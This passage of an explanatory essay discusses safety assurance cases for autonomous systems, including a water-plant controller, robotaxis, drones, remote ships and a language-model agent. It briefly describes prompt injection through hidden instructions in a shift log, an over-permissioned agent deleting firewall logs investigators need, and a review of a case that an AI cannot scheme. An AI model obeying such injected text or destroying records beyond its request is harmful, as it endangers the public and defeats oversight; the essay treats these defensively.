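If the supplier trains a separate model for each plant, the towns can't pool their years of operating experience as if they had tested one controller. They could still pool evidence about shared equipment, such as the dosing pump and the flow switch. IEC 61508 uses the term "proven in use" for reliability claims based on past service, and IEC has revised its guidance on such claims for the standard's third edition.

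### What changes for a robotaxi fleet

A robotaxi has no practical equivalent of the small dosing pump, because a device that limited the car to 10 miles an hour would prevent most deaths but also most useful trips. The assurance case therefore depends much more on the driving software. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes the older car standards, which deal with equipment faults and functional shortcomings, as insufficient for SAE Levels 3 to 5.

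The acceptable failure rate must also depend on the size of the fleet. One dangerous failure in ten years might be tolerable for a waterworks with a cap. At the same rate per car, a fleet of 4,000 would have 400 a year, more than one a day. A fleet that size accumulates 30 car-years of service in under three days, but it may not rain in that time, so the evidence may not cover wet roads.

The case needs a claim that the car can detect when it has left its operating limits. Cars in service have failed to do this in floods, in smoke and at closed freeway lanes. The case also needs claims about when the car should stop and when it should stay stopped. Given the Cruise crash, for example, a developer should have to show that a car won't move after a collision until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath.

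Some claims concern the whole fleet, such as how long cars will wait for help during a power cut, and tests of one car can't support them. A company could send its control room 1,500 simulated requests in ten minutes and measure how long the last one takes to be answered. It could also limit the number of cars in service to what the staff can handle.

### What changes for a delivery drone

Gohar and colleagues use a small drone to show how a doubt can defeat a claim. The claim is that the drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the doubt is that it may meet unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second and has to return from 4 kilometres away. In still air the trip takes 200 seconds, so its operator keeps enough charge for 300. Against a wind of 12 metres per second, it would take

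4,000/(20 − 12) = 500 seconds

and the battery would run out 1.6 kilometres short. A wind sensor at the launch site might give no warning. The drone could estimate the wind on its way out and turn back while it still has enough charge, but the operator would need evidence that the estimate is accurate over hills and between buildings.

A drone with a low battery has to land wherever it can. The assurance case therefore needs a list of safe landing places along each route, and evidence that they are safe at the time of the flight, since a school playing field that is empty at 7 a.m. may be full at noon. A separate device can stop the motors and open a parachute when the drone strays too far. This limits where a faulty drone can go, but people underneath are still at risk.

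Satellite interference can affect every drone in an area at once, so the operator also has to show that one supervisor could handle a mass landing. The assurance case needs further argument if learned controllers keep the drones apart. Reinforcement learning gave the best results in simulation, but the standards committee doesn't expect to finish its analysis of that method until mid-2027.

### What changes for a remotely supervised cargo ship

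Much of a ship's assurance case concerns the handover from software to a person ashore. DNV's *AROS Class Notations* distinguishes remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy, with control aboard, ashore or shared. The owner should make a separate claim for each mode the ship will use and for each change between modes.

A ship at 12 knots covers a nautical mile in five minutes. If drills show that an operator may need five minutes to take over, the software has to detect a problem at least a nautical mile before the last point at which the ship can still turn or stop in time. The owner could make this an operating limit by using supervised autonomy only where there is enough sea room and putting a crew aboard for the harbour approach.

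A ship's assurance case needs separate evidence that the link to shore is reliable. A link that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If outages happened at random, one in 200 requests for help would fail. But a storm can cause an emergency and interrupt the link at the same time, so the owner needs measurements of the link's reliability in bad weather.

The case must also show how the ship will do work that may not appear in any sailor's job description, such as smelling smoke or noticing that cargo has begun to shift. A trial with a crew aboard can reveal these tasks if the owner records every time the crew steps in. Without those records, a voyage in which the crew corrected the software's mistakes will look like a success. Because so few autonomous ships are in service, the case depends mostly on drills, simulated encounters and the records from crewed trials.

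Vogler, Sames and colleagues, some of whom work at DNV, report that projects have relied on case-by-case qualification and broad guidelines, which led to inconsistent interpretations of the safety required. DNV's common rules may help reviewers compare ships.

### What a language-model agent adds

Suppose the town adds a language-model agent that reads the weather forecast and the shift log and proposes a chlorine target every hour. Because its answers can vary, testers have to run each scenario many times. If the agent proposes a dangerous target in one run out of 500, testers who run the scenario once have a 99.8% chance of missing the fault. They would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At the same rate, the agent would make about 18 dangerous proposals a year.

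Instructions hidden in the shift log are harder to test for. The 3/r rule assumes that failures happen at random, whereas an attacker looks for wording that works and can then use it every day. Even a million harmless log entries would be little evidence of how the agent responds to such wording. The utility should therefore assume that an attacker can control the agent, and show that the agent's permissions still prevent serious harm.

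*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that manage computer networks, treats independent checks, the ability to reverse an action and tools with strictly defined inputs as part of the assurance. In the waterworks, the tool that sets the target could accept only numbers between 0.8 and 1.5 mg/L. The plant can reverse a change to the target, but it cannot recover water that has already reached the town.

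An agent with broad permissions can cause damage while carrying out an ordinary request. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security patches and also has permission to delete files. Someone asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes records that investigators may need. A waterworks agent with access to alarm records could do the same.

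Supplier updates can make earlier evidence obsolete. If the agent uses an online model, the supplier may change or retire it while the utility's own software stays the same. The contract should fix the model version and give the utility time to repeat its tests before any change. If the supplier replaces the model every year, 30 plants would have to run each version all year to collect 30 plant-years of evidence on it.

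*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that testing alone can't provide systematic assurance, because nobody can list all the ways such an agent might fail. It cites a 2024 benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety. Newer models may do better, but the benchmark could still miss some failures, so the case for limiting permissions would remain even if scores improved.

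### Claims that developers can't yet support

A utility can't show that a language-model agent will resist every hidden instruction, so its assurance case must not depend on that claim. The utility also can't count one learned model as a backup for another without testing how often both fail on the same inputs, even if the models come from different suppliers.

In aviation, the new standard offers no agreed way to support a learned system whose failure could be catastrophic. There is evidence for less critical tasks. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the decision.

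Robotaxi companies can't yet show that their cars cause fewer deaths than careful, sober drivers. A water utility also can't rely on simulator experiments to show that its operators will notice a rare fault after years of quiet shifts.

### When the case becomes paperwork

A safety case can miss a fatal hazard. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the type between 2001 and 2004 in consultation with the defence company QinetiQ, according to *DesCert* (2022). Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that a careful case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his finding that those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown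 for 30 years.

Critics see this as a weakness of the method, because the people who write the case usually want the system approved and can collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety". A utility that has already paid for a dosing controller has a similar incentive. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", but the British government rejected this and three others of his 84 recommendations, according to the military aviation authority set up after his review (UK MAA, 2014).

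It is also unclear how much safety cases reduce accidents. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) reports no conclusive evidence that they are effective, partly because meaningful statistics are hard to obtain. Safety cases are easy to do badly, so they need safeguards even if, as supporters can argue, the Nimrod case failed because of poor work.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends an active search for doubts, including whole countercases. As a safeguard, the town could pay an engineer who had no part in the project to spend a week writing the strongest case that the controller will harm someone. The expense would be justified if the engineer found the problem of double-strength chlorine.

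Independent reviewers can also find gaps that the developer missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model could not scheme against its developers. The reviewers also worry that published criticism could discourage companies from sharing their cases. Reviewers need more than nominal independence. QinetiQ was supposed to be the independent adviser on the Nimrod case, and Haddon-Cave criticized its work too. A reviewer needs access to the raw data, enough time, and a fee that doesn't depend on the conclusion.

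Measured warning signs can show that an assurance case is wrong after everyone has signed it. They work best when the company has agreed in advance how it will respond. Before the 2025 school year, for example, Waymo could have committed to keeping its cars off school routes at pick-up times after a third illegal pass of a stopped school bus in one city. Because Waymo had made no such commitment, Austin's school district could only ask it for a pause, and Waymo refused.
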